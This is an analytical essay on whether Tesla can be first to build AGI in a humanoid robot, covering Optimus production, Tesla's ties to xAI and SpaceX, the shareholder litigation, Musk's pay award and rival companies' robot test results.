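According to 量子位, Musk said at the December meeting that no direct competitor could yet mass-produce humanoid robots. That is hard to accept as stated, since Chinese companies have already shipped thousands of humanoids. If he meant robots with humanlike hands, built at car-factory volumes, then no company, including Tesla, can do it yet.

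Manufacturing could still give Tesla an advantage in the race to AGI in a humanoid, mainly because robots supply practice data. Tesla would need 57 weeks to build 20,000 robots for the Academy at 350 a week, or 20 weeks at 1,000 a week. If it had kept up its August rate, it would have built about 6,000 by early December, although some of those would have worn out or gone to other jobs.

Tesla can also afford to build the robots. 凤凰网 reported that the cost of making an Optimus was approaching the expected cost of making a Cybercab, which Tesla offers for $29,990. Even if the early robots cost $100,000 each, 20,000 of them would cost $2 billion. According to 苏, Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter and had $45 billion in cash and short-term investments.

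Large fleets also expose rare mistakes sooner. If a robot makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, a laboratory with ten robots working 16 hours a day will see it about once every two months. A fleet of 20,000 working the same hours would produce 32 cases a day, enough for engineers to find the cause and train the robot to avoid the error. A large fleet would also expose hardware failures, such as broken tendons and worn fingertips, sooner.

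However, the Academy needs only 20,000 robots, which is 2% of the million a year that the Fremont line should eventually make. Tesla could therefore miss its production targets badly and still have enough robots for its training plan, as long as their hands lasted. This makes production volume a poor test of the AGI claim, whether critics cite the million-a-year target or supporters cite the factory.

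Adding robots also has diminishing returns. If Optimus followed the power law that Generalist AI found, a fleet 20 times as large, collecting 20 times as much data, would reduce the prediction error to 20^(−α) of its earlier level, which is 41% if α is 0.3 and 74% if α is 0.1. Either would be a worthwhile improvement, but Tesla couldn't infer from it whether the robot could do a job that nobody had thought to include in the training.

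The unfinished hand also makes the data less useful. When V3 picks up a cup, the recording includes its joint movements and fingertip readings. If the commercial version has different fingers, Tesla will have to convert those recordings, and the touch data may not convert well. Settling the hand's design before filling the Academy would be better, but Tesla would lose time against its rivals.

Selling robots could also draw Tesla away from building a general robot. The first outside customers will be industrial companies, and a warehouse manager who buys an Optimus wants it to do one job all night without stopping. Engineers who spend 2028 getting it to do that will make it more reliable, which a general robot also needs, but they won't be teaching it unrelated tasks such as cooking. To get the variety its training plan depends on, Tesla would have to deliberately send robots into many different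 homes and workplaces, including places where they earn nothing.

The strongest link between the factory and AGI may be that AGI would make the factory more valuable. If Tesla or anyone else trained a policy that worked in any kitchen, demand for capable robot bodies would jump, and a company with a working line at Fremont could supply them years before a competitor that had only prototypes. The line would then determine who profits from a general robot and how quickly it spreads, but it would have had much less effect on who made the first one.

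## Who would build the AI and who would gain

Tesla could build a million good robots without making the AGI inside them. xAI has told its investors that it will develop AI for robots like Optimus, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, in which Tesla holds a tiny stake. If the robot's general intelligence came from xAI, even a highly capable Optimus would not show that Tesla is "one of the companies to make AGI".

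### What each company told its investors

The idea that xAI might supply the AI is older than the post. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a proposal that investors had seen. According to the summary in *Elon Musk’s xAI startup could help Tesla* (Ma, 2024), Tesla would license xAI's models to help power FSD, a voice assistant and Optimus, and would share revenue with xAI in return. xAI's share would depend on how much of its technology Tesla used. For FSD, xAI had discussed an even split.

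Musk denied this in 2024. He wrote that Tesla had learned a lot from xAI's engineers but had "no need to license anything from xAI", and that xAI's models were far too big to run on a car's computer. He also said that xAI was working on AGI, while Tesla was working on "real-world AI" and would build the brain of Optimus. In his March 2026 post, he said Tesla would make AGI as well.

In January 2026, however, xAI's executives told investors that they aimed to "develop self-sufficient AI to power robots like Tesla's Optimus", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk’s xAI tells investors it will build AI for Tesla Optimus*, which relied on a Bloomberg report. The word "like" leaves room for other companies' robots, in which case Tesla's competitors might be able to buy the same AI.

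Electrek concluded that Tesla could end up as little more than a contract manufacturer for xAI, which goes further than the evidence. xAI's executives had described a goal to investors, not a contract, and the company was losing about a billion dollars a month, so it had good reason to talk about large future markets. But xAI's investors and Tesla's investors had each heard that their own company would make the most valuable part of the robot, so at least one group would be partly disappointed.

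Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI later that month came with a framework agreement between the companies. Tesla described the agreement as a way to evaluate possible AI collaborations, with Tesla bringing AI into the physical world and xAI making digital products such as Grok. Tesla didn't specify there which company would make the AI for Optimus. According to Mathews, Tesla's executives said the investment would save Tesla from spending similar resources on AI itself, and Musk said it would help Tesla manage huge fleets of cars and robots. The saving only makes sense if Tesla plans to use some of xAI's work instead of repeating it.

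Musk also said he was "just doing what shareholders asked us to do". This is partly true. At the November 2025 shareholder meeting, a non-binding proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI got more votes for than against, but so many shareholders abstained that it didn't pass under Tesla's rules.

### Grok as the navigator

On 11 March 2026, a week after the AGI post, Musk announced a joint project of the two companies named Digital Optimus, or Macrohard (a joke about Microsoft). It is software with no robot body, and it does office work by watching a computer screen and using the mouse and keyboard. In the post, which Teslarati (2026) reproduced, Musk wrote that the project came out of the investment agreement. He said Grok would be the "master conductor/navigator", while Tesla's AI would process and act on the last five seconds of screen content. The project was still going in July, when Statementdog's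 *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary and transcript of Tesla's earnings call, listed it among Tesla's joint work with SpaceX.

The same arrangement would suit a robot. Suppose someone asks Optimus to make dinner for four, one of whom can't eat nuts. Grok, running in a data centre, would choose the dish, check the ingredients and send the robot short instructions, such as "take the large pan from the lower cupboard". Tesla's network, on the robot's own chip, would turn each instruction into joint movements, updating them many times a second.

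The reason for the split is speed. A glass that slips off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A large model may need longer than that to begin its answer, while a policy that makes 20 decisions a second can make seven or eight. But a few seconds' delay doesn't matter when the robot is choosing a recipe, and a bigger model is likely to choose better.

Who made the resulting AGI depends on where the general part of the intelligence is:

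| Who supplies the AI | What Tesla would own | Would the AGI be Tesla's? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla trains both the planner and the movement network | The whole robot | Yes |
| Grok plans and Tesla's network moves the body | The movement network, the body and the robot data | Only in part |
| Tesla licenses a copy of Grok and retrains it on robot data | Whatever the licence allows | Arguable |
| xAI supplies all of it | The body | No |

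The second row is closest to Digital Optimus and to Musk's suggestion that Grok could guide the robot. Musk wants Optimus to work for several hours without a larger AI, so a practical test would be to disconnect Grok for that long. If the robot could still plan a meal, replace a missing ingredient and work out how to use an unfamiliar oven, Tesla would have a strong claim to have made an AGI. The general intelligence would be in Grok if the robot could only finish the washing-up that Grok had already assigned.

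This test may be too hard on Tesla. Several companies sell access to models that can plan a dinner, but nobody sells hands and movement software that can cook one in a stranger's kitchen. If that is still true when Tesla builds the first general robot using another company's planner, Tesla will have made the rarer part, and most people would probably credit it with the robot, just as they credit a phone to the brand on the back. But Tesla's rivals can rent a planner too, so renting one wouldn't put Tesla ahead of them.

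### SpaceX buys xAI, and the merger talks fail

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Tesla's $2 billion of xAI shares then became about 19 million SpaceX shares, according to INDmoney, an investment site. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that US regulators cleared the conversion in March. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June, and Tesla booked an after-tax gain of $763 million on the stake that quarter.

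That is a good return, but the stake gives Tesla almost no share in the AI. Even if it had doubled to $4 billion, it would be about 0.2% of a company worth $1.79 trillion. If AI for robots added $100 billion to SpaceX's value, Tesla's part would be about $220 million.

A merger would have settled the matter by putting Grok, Tesla's networks and the robots under one company. On 20 October Musk confirmed that Tesla and SpaceX were discussing one and said it was "a good idea". One of his reasons was cooperation on superintelligence software, according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). Each board had formed a special committee without Musk, since he would have been on both sides of the deal, but SpaceX had said that any deal would still need his approval. On 3 December Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board and led its committee, told shareholders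 that the talks were making progress but had not produced an agreement, as Reuters reported in *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026).

The talks were over four days later. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors dated 7 December, attributed this to a failure to agree on terms, including how much each company was worth. Tesla dissolved its committee, and SpaceX said it would continue with its "stand-alone strategy and mission". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* that Tesla's shares fell by more than 11% that morning. Investors had pushed up the price in the hope of a deal, so the fall is weak evidence of what they thought of Tesla's AI.

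Any use of Grok in Optimus therefore remains a deal between two companies with different owners, which have to agree on a price. They already do a lot of business together. SpaceX bought $626 million worth of Tesla's Megapack batteries in the first nine months of 2026, and the two are planning the Terafab chip factory. Sales of Megapacks to other customers give an idea of a fair price, but there are no comparable sales for the AI in the first general-purpose robot.

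The price is a sensitive subject because Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX and nearly a fifth of Tesla. Suppose the AI in Optimus earned a profit of $10 billion a year. If Tesla kept all of it, about $2 billion would belong to Musk and $8 billion to Tesla's other shareholders. If SpaceX kept it, about $4.5 billion would belong to Musk, and Tesla's other shareholders would get almost nothing. This difference explains why some shareholders went to court, but it doesn't show that Musk would steer the profit to SpaceX. His pay award gives him a reason to keep it at Tesla.

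### The shareholder lawsuit

In June 2024 a union pension fund and two individual investors sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware, as reported in Law360's *Tesla Investors Sue Over Musk's Extracurricular xAI Diversion*. They brought a derivative suit, meaning that they sued on Tesla's behalf and any compensation would go to Tesla. They allege that Musk broke his duty to Tesla by founding xAI as a separate company and then giving it people and chips that Tesla needed.

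According to Basenor's *xAI-Tesla 'Digital Optimus' Deal Could Sink Musk in Court* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that at least 11 Tesla employees joined xAI and that Musk diverted thousands of Nvidia H100 chips, which Tesla had ordered for training. They want the court to transfer Musk's shares in xAI to Tesla. Since SpaceX has bought xAI, the court would presumably have to award SpaceX shares or money instead.

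Musk admitted in 2024 that he had redirected chips, but said that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. If so, Tesla lost no computing power at the time. It may still have lost a valuable place in Nvidia's queue, since every AI company wanted those chips. Musk also said that one engineer who moved to xAI would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. That is plausible for someone with offers from several AI companies, but it can't be checked for all 11.

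The other directors made a more general argument through their lawyer, Boris Feldman, who warned the court at a hearing in October 2025 against becoming "a corporate nanny" that oversees every business decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction*. He had a point, since many executives have interests in more than one company, and Tesla's shareholders have always known that Musk does. But very few executives run two companies that both promise AGI.

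No court has yet decided who is right about xAI. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas on 13 June 2024, the same day the last of three related suits reached the Delaware court. It later adopted a bylaw requiring derivative suits to go to Texas courts. On 13 April 2026 the Delaware judge, Bonnie David, dismissed the cases because of that bylaw. A month later the investors asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive them, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026) reported.

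The choice of state matters because Texas lets companies set a minimum shareholding for derivative suits, and Tesla has set it at 3%. At a market value of $1.62 trillion, that is about $49 billion of shares, far more than a union pension fund could own. If the investors lose the appeal, their case is probably over, even if their complaint about the chips and engineers is sound.

### Musk's pay award

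In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could make Musk by far the best-paid executive in history. The board had told them in a letter that the vote was about whether they wanted to keep Musk and motivate him to make Tesla "the most valuable company in the world" (Tesla, 2025).

The award has twelve parts, each worth about 35 million shares. To earn one, Musk has to reach both a target for Tesla's market value and an operational target. The market values start at $2 trillion and end at $8.5 trillion. Eight of the operational targets are for profit, and the other four are for products:

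- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million active FSD subscriptions
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation
- 1 million robots delivered

The proxy statement that Tesla sent shareholders before the vote defines a robot loosely, as any physical product that moves and uses AI, as long as Tesla makes it or has it made and it isn't a Tesla vehicle. It doesn't need legs, hands or the ability to do more than one job, so a million AI-guided floor cleaners might count. The AI could also come from xAI. Musk can therefore earn this part of the award without Tesla building AGI or being first at anything.

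The sums are very large. On 3 December 2026 Tesla's shares closed at $424.76, which made the company worth about $1.68 trillion, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). At $2 trillion, a share would cost about $506. The award deducts $334.09 from the value of each share, so one part would be worth

35.3 million × ($506 − $334) ≈ $6 billion

Musk has to hold the shares for five years after earning them, and none fully belong to him until at least seven and a half years after the grant, so a brief jump in the share price after an exciting post wouldn't earn him this money. He does better if Tesla becomes much more valuable and stays that way.

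Tesla is more cautious about the robots in its accounts than Musk is in his posts. Each quarter, the company has to judge which operational targets it will probably reach within the award's ten years, because it must start recording the cost of those. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Tesla (2026) listed only the target of 20 million vehicles. So at the end of March, less than four weeks after the AGI post, Tesla did not consider it probable that it would deliver a million robots by 2035, even though it was planning a line to build a million a year.

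This is less damning than it looks, because companies are often slow to call a target for a new product probable, and Tesla had a financial reason to wait, since the vehicle target alone came with about $10 billion of future expense. But Tesla wrote that it considers its product plans and competition when making these judgements, and it could have reached a different conclusion if it had been confident about Optimus.

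### Eighty per cent of revenue

At the December shareholder meeting, Musk estimated that Optimus could in the long run bring in 80% of Tesla's revenue, the Cybercab about 15% and everything else about 5%, 东方财富网 reported. He called these figures rough.

If "everything else" brought in about $94.8 billion a year, Tesla's entire revenue in 2025, and that was only 5% of the total, Tesla's revenue would be $1.9 trillion a year, including $1.5 trillion from Optimus. At $30,000 each, that is about 50 million robots a year, or the full planned output of fifty Fremont lines. The number of robots could be lower if Tesla's other businesses shrank or if it rented robots out for a total of more than $30,000 each.

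Optimus could also provide 80% of Tesla's revenue while much of the profit from it went to SpaceX. This could happen if Tesla paid xAI half of what Optimus earned, like the split xAI once discussed for FSD.

### The "robot army"

Musk has said he cares more about the votes that come with the shares than about the money. On the October 2025 earnings call, two weeks before shareholders voted on the award, he predicted that Optimus would be an "incredible surgeon" and help end poverty, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. He also said he worried about building a "robot army" and then being ousted, and that he wouldn't be comfortable building it without "strong influence" over it. He wanted enough votes to have that influence, but not so many that shareholders couldn't fire him if he went insane.

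His position has become stronger since then. Tesla's *Commitments and Contingencies* records that the Delaware Supreme Court restored his 2018 pay package in December 2025. He now has about 20% of the votes, and the full 2025 award would raise that to more than 25%.

This argument has some merit, because millions of capable robots could do a lot of harm under the wrong management, and a hostile investor might care only about next year's profit. But giving Musk more votes offers no protection against his own mistakes. He accepted this when he said that shareholders should still be able to fire him.

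Musk has about 84% of the votes at SpaceX, and a provision stops the company from firing him, TechSpot reported, citing the Financial Times. If Optimus ran on Grok, he would have almost complete control over the robot's planning, however Tesla's shareholders voted. If he is as worried about control as he says, he is therefore likely to be tempted to put the most important AI in SpaceX. He has used the possibility of such a move as leverage before, saying in early 2024 that he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes.

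### How much the incentives matter

Musk gains if people believe that Tesla will be first to build AGI in a humanoid robot. The belief supports Tesla's share price, helps the company recruit engineers and makes shareholders more willing to give him votes. His word is therefore weaker evidence for the claim, because he might well have written the same post if Tesla were behind.

Some invented numbers show how much weaker the post is as evidence. Suppose that, before the post, an observer thought there was a 20% chance that Tesla was on course to be first. Suppose too that Musk would write such a post 90% of the time if Tesla was on course. If he would write it only 10% of the time when Tesla wasn't, the post should raise the observer's estimate to 69%. If he would write it 60% of the time when Tesla wasn't, the post should raise the estimate only to 27%.

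Even in the second case the estimate goes up slightly. A motive to exaggerate isn't evidence that the claim is false, and the leaders of rival robotics companies have similar motives. Musk's award also gives him a strong reason to build a million robots, and he can direct tens of billions of dollars towards it.

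## The other companies that could be first

Musk has told investors several times that no other company's humanoid robots compare with Tesla's. On the April 2025 earnings call he said, "I don't think there's any company in any country that can match Tesla". He was a little concerned that Chinese companies would take second to tenth place in the world, but was confident that Tesla would be first. Lim reported in *Elon Musk worries Chinese companies will fill out the world’s top 10* (2025) that the call ended before he gave any reasons.

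In October 2026 Musk again claimed that nobody was close. Lambert disagreed and thought the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics looked at least as far along as Tesla.

Reports of what Musk said in December conflict. According to 量子位, he told shareholders that no direct competitor anywhere could mass-produce humanoids. 凤凰网 reported that a shareholder had asked him whether, Chinese companies aside, any American company could produce robots on Tesla's scale. Musk replied that he had not yet seen a company outside China that could, and that the manufacturing competitors he was watching were all Chinese. If this fuller account is right, he accepts that Tesla has serious rivals in manufacturing, which he usually presents as one of its strengths.

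### How many robots the rivals ship

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot of Shanghai and Unitree of Hangzhou, ship most of the world's humanoids. The table below combines counts by two research firms, Omdia for 2025 and Counterpoint Research for the first half of 2026. 杨 reported the Counterpoint count in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026).

| Maker | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
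|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | About 9,700 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | More than 7,000 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Figure | 150 | Fewer than 650 |
| Tesla | 150 | Fewer than 650 |
| All makers | About 13,000 | More than 22,000 |

Leju, another Chinese company, came fifth with 650 robots shipped. XPeng, Boston Dynamics and the home-robot company 1X were outside the top five, so each must have shipped fewer than 650.

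Musk was right that Chinese companies would dominate the ranking, but they also took first place. All of Counterpoint's top five are Chinese. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the share of non-Chinese makers below 3%, which would be fewer than 660 robots out of Counterpoint's total.

These counts are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) listed another estimate of 19,100 for the same six months, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reported that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% in a year. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, well above Omdia's figure. Some of the difference probably comes from how each firm defines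 a humanoid. Counterpoint, for example, counts Galbot's robots, which have two arms on a wheeled base.

Shipments also understate Tesla's output, because Tesla keeps its robots. At 350 a week, roughly its rate in August, Tesla would build 4,550 in a quarter. AgiBot shipped about 4,600 in the third quarter, a little below its quarterly average for the first half. That estimate combines AgiBot's 28.8% share, from HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, with Counterpoint's count of about 16,000 humanoids, which 东方财富网 reported in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). So by the autumn Tesla may have been building robots about as fast as AgiBot, the market leader.

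AgiBot still has a long head start. It had built 20,000 robots by September and earned nearly $300 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That revenue works out to at most about $31,000 per robot shipped, so the robots are not very expensive.

Most of them also do undemanding work. Entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's first-half count. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots, for example, work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. A company can ship thousands of robots to perform at shopping centres without getting closer to AGI, so Musk could still be right about who has the most capable humanoid even if he is wrong about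 who makes the most.

### What the rivals' robots can do

Google DeepMind has published the most useful numbers. Its Gemini Robotics 2 models, released on 30 July 2026, work on two levels. The upper level, Gemini Robotics ER 2, watches the scene, talks to people and divides a job into steps. Hansen and Xu call it a "high-level brain for robots" in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. A vision-language-action model then turns each step into whole-body movements, from the legs to the fingertips.

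DeepMind doesn't make a humanoid, so it tested the system on Apollo 2, a robot from the Texan company Apptronik. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, and humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* give the same results:

| Task for Apollo 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick something up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick something up from a table | 68.4% |
| Pick something up from the floor | 45.7% |
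| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Handle a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

The rates for the last five tasks, which need fingers, are all multiples of 4%. This suggests 25 attempts at each, though DeepMind may have made 50 or 100. With 25 attempts, the 36% rate for screwing in a bulb means nine successes, and the true rate could be anywhere between 20% and 55%. The 23 successes at unscrewing a bulb would put that rate between 75% and 98%, so the difference between the two tasks is real. Screwing a bulb in takes much more precision than taking one out, because the robot has to line up the thread and keep it lined up while it turns the bulb.

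A robot that fails two out of three attempts to fit a light bulb is a long way from AGI in a humanoid. But Optimus might do no better. Tesla hasn't published comparable figures, and Utomo points out that it hasn't even named the model that runs Optimus. Musk may have seen internal results that support his claim that nobody is close, but outsiders can't check it.

Apollo 2 did the finger tasks with a SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). Tesla's 2024 hand also had 22. Rivals can buy the SharpaWave instead of spending years designing a hand this complex, although nobody has shown that it would survive a year of factory work.

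DeepMind's other important partner is Boston Dynamics, which has worked on legged robots for longer than almost anyone. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to put Gemini Robotics models into the new Atlas humanoid, starting with work in car factories, according to Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* (2026). Boston Dynamics said that month that every Atlas it would build in 2026 was already committed to Hyundai or DeepMind. Hyundai plans a factory that would make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. That is far fewer than Tesla's Fremont line would make, but more than the Optimus Academy would need.

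#### Figure and 1X

Figure, a start-up in California, has published a longer record of factory work than Tesla has. Its previous robot, Figure 02, spent about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure says the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about one every 50 seconds. Because the job hardly varied, this is good evidence that the robot is durable but only weak evidence that it can handle different kinds of work.

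Figure's AI, Helix, also uses a large model to interpret the scene and a small, fast one to move the body. In June 2025 Figure reported a test at a conveyor belt, where the robot had to turn each parcel so that a scanner could read the label. After training on 60 hours of demonstrations, it took about four seconds per parcel and positioned the label correctly about 95% of the time. For its newer Helix 02 model, Figure released a four-minute video of a robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher. The sequence is much longer than any household clip in Tesla's May 2025 video, but Utomo notes that Figure published no success rates for Helix 02.

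1X is selling to private homes first. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid that weighs 30 kilograms, at $20,000. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely, and 1X uses the recordings to help train it. The company has also developed an unusual control model that generates a short video of NEO doing the task, then works out which movements would produce that video.

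In the best-known outside test of NEO, in October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter watched the robot take about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person controlled it throughout, so the test measured the robot's body and not its AI. NEO may have improved a lot since then. Even a slow robot can be valuable to 1X, though, because each customer's home has different rooms and objects, and Physical Intelligence found that training on this kind of variety helps a robot work in places it has never seen.

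#### AI without a humanoid, and humanoids without much AI

Physical Intelligence trains models for other companies' robots, most of which have two arms and simple grippers, and doesn't make a humanoid of its own. In December 2025 it tried its π₀.₆ model on a set of household challenges, such as using a key and washing a greasy frying pan, that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a robot Olympics. After extra training on each task, the robots succeeded on average 52% of the time, which is respectable for such fiddly jobs. But because of that training, the result doesn't show how they would handle a new request.

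Unitree's most popular humanoid, the G1, is about 1.3 metres tall and went on sale at $16,000. Many of Unitree's buyers are universities that write their own software. According to Utomo, Unitree has released its own vision-language-action model without any evaluation. The best results on its robots come from other organizations. NVIDIA, for example, trained a policy entirely in simulation to open doors with a G1, using only the robot's camera. The policy opened real doors up to 31.7% faster than human operators controlling the same robot.

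This arrangement makes Unitree unlikely to be first, though it is a useful supplier. A laboratory that developed a much better control policy could buy a few hundred of Unitree's robots and start testing within weeks.

AgiBot makes both the robots and the AI. Since 2024 it has run a data-collection centre in Shanghai, where operators steered about 100 robots through household, shop and factory tasks. AgiBot publicly released the resulting dataset of more than a million recordings. In tests on real robots, the model AgiBot trained on this data succeeded more than 60% of the time at complex tasks and clearly beat an earlier open model. The centre resembles Tesla's planned Optimus Academy, but it is much smaller and relies on people to steer the robots. AgiBot has therefore had two years to learn what this kind of data is useful for.

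XPeng is the rival most like Tesla. It makes electric cars, driving software and its own AI chips, and wants to reuse all three in a humanoid named IRON. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in November 2025 that a robot's hand had lasted only about a month when XPeng tried it on factory work, so the first IRON robots would greet visitors and give tours. A year later, Musk described the same problem of hands lasting only about a month. Lambert may be right that XPeng is as far along as Tesla, but it is hard to tell because both companies have shown their robots mostly on stage and in videos.

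### Where Grok stands

Musk also said in his post that Tesla will be "one of the companies to make AGI", with or without a robot. The strongest general models available to the public in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and xAI's Grok is behind them. In July, DeepMind compared its robot planner with Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and one of Google's own general models, but not with Grok.

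In an older comparison, from October 2025, the start-up Andon Labs connected several language models to a robot vacuum cleaner and gave them office errands, such as finding the butter and delivering it to someone who had moved. The best model completed 40% of the work, Grok 4 completed 23%, and people using the same robot averaged 95%. These models are all now out of date, but the test shows that a year ago even the leaders were poor at directing a very simple robot.

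Being behind doesn't rule out Musk's claim. If xAI reached AGI a year after OpenAI, it would still be one of the companies to have made it, and AI companies have often caught up with each other within months. But xAI belongs to SpaceX, so its success would make SpaceX one of those companies rather than Tesla.

Tesla has no public language model of its own to rank. Accounts named "SpaceX Super Intelligence" and "Tesla Super Intelligence" presented Groktimus, which combines Grok with Tesla's vision technology to play games. The names suggest that Tesla's AI group has large ambitions. 함 wrote that the demonstration was meant to show off technology for controlling Optimus, and that foreign media wanted someone to verify it.

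### Could AGI from elsewhere go into any robot?

Grok's position matters for the robot claim too, because there is a serious argument that the company with the best general AI will also be first to build a humanoid AGI. Most of what a general robot needs to know doesn't depend on its particular body. It has to understand requests, make plans, notice that a pan is burning and work out what an unfamiliar machine is for. An AGI in a data centre could already do this, and its maker could then buy a humanoid from one of several companies. The AGI could also do much of the remaining engineering, such as writing the simulator and designing the training. On this view, the first humanoid AGI would follow soon after the first digital one, in whatever body its maker could get, and Tesla's factory would make little difference.

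DeepMind's work offers some support. ER 2 can pass instructions to any company's movement model, and in one demonstration it directed Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch popcorn. According to Utomo, a smaller model in the same family can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. Google is also moving its newest general models into robotics quickly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a November survey of the field, cites Google's announcements of two Gemini 4 models for robots, made only months after ER 2.

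Better planners already improve robots that other people have built. When DeepMind used ER 2 to direct a real robot's movement model, it scored 60.0%, compared with 48.6% for ER 1.6, released in April, and the gain didn't require redesigning the robot's hands.

The usual reply is that skilled movement depends on touch, timing and physical experience, and that text contains almost none of these. DeepMind ran the same planners in another way that helps to test this. In place of the robot's movement model, a person controlled the robot and carried out the planner's instructions:

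| What carried out the instructions | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A person controlling the robot | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A movement model on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A movement model in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

A person brings a lifetime of physical experience, so the 14-point gap between 74% and 60% roughly measures what the robot's movement model lacks, which supports the reply. But ER 2 also fell 26 points short of a perfect score when a person did the moving, and better general AI might recover much of that. Planning therefore seems to have been at least as big a problem as movement on these tasks. The result would probably be different for jobs like fitting a light bulb, where the plan is trivial and the robot's fingers are the problem.

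Physical Intelligence ran a more direct test during its robot Olympics. It took a model that had been trained on images and text but not on robot data, and gave it the same recordings of each task as π₀.₆. The model never completed a task, and on average got about 9% of the way through, compared with 72% for π₀.₆. A few hours of examples were therefore enough only for the model that had already learned to control robots. The image-and-text model was small by 2026 standards, and a far more capable one might learn more from the same recordings, but the result is good evidence that physical data can't be skipped.

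Timing is a more practical obstacle. Utomo reports that the version of ER 2 that accepts live video takes at most one image a second. That is too slow for a robot to catch a falling glass. DeepMind and Figure both pair a large model with a faster one for this reason, and AGI in a data centre would still need a good control policy running on the robot.

### General models as robot engineers

General AI might overcome the shortage of physical skill by helping train that local policy. Researchers have been testing this since 2023, when a team led by NVIDIA published a method called Eureka. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote the scoring rules for reinforcement learning on 29 simulated robot tasks, then revised them after reading the results of each training run. Its rules worked better than those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, and a simulated hand trained with them learned to spin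 a pen.

These results were all in simulation. In a 2024 follow-up, GPT-4 also chose how much to vary friction, weight and other physical properties during training, so that the policy would work on a real four-legged robot. The robot walked 34% faster than one trained with human-designed settings, and it learned to balance on a yoga ball. GPT-4 is very weak by the standards of late 2026, but both experiments relied on a simulator that was accurate enough for the task, and better scoring rules can't make up for an inaccurate simulator.

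In a 2025 experiment closer to everyday engineering, Anthropic asked two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog. Only one team could use Anthropic's Claude model. That team finished seven of the eight tasks, while the other finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Because the experiment compared only two teams, some of the difference could be due to who was on each. It also measured how much AI helps people and did not test whether AI can do the work alone.

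*Show-Harness* (2026) goes further, at least in its subtitle, "Just a VLM Agent Can Play Robots". A VLM is a general model that handles images and text and has no special training in movement. If agents like this become good at delicate work, the case for collecting years of robot data will be much weaker.

Whether Tesla's robots give it an advantage depends heavily on how quickly AGI could learn to use a body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has AGI in a data centre first and xAI catches up nine months later. If the rival then needs 24 months to train its robots, and Tesla needs only 12 because it has a larger fleet, Tesla will finish after 21 months, three months before the rival. But if the AGI is good enough at robotics research to cut both training times to a quarter, the rival will finish after six months, before Tesla has received AGI from xAI.

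Tesla could avoid the wait by renting the rival's model. It might then have the first humanoid robot with AGI, but another company would have built the AGI.

### What Tesla has that the others lack

Tesla's clearest advantage over the start-ups is money. Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 1.8 billion yuan, or about $270 million at the exchange rate Global Times used. Tesla spent ten times that on research and development in the third quarter alone. It also has its own chips, factories where it can test the robots, and a production line designed to build far more of them than any rival plans to. Tesla could have thousands of robots to help it improve its control policy, while a start-up with a better policy might have 50.

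These advantages are much weaker against Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, is richer than Tesla, designs its own AI chips and has one of the three strongest families of general models. It lacks a humanoid factory, but Hyundai intends to build one. Hyundai also makes several times as many cars as Tesla, so it has plenty of factory jobs for robots to learn. Together, Google, Boston Dynamics and Hyundai have nearly everything Tesla has, as well as better general AI.

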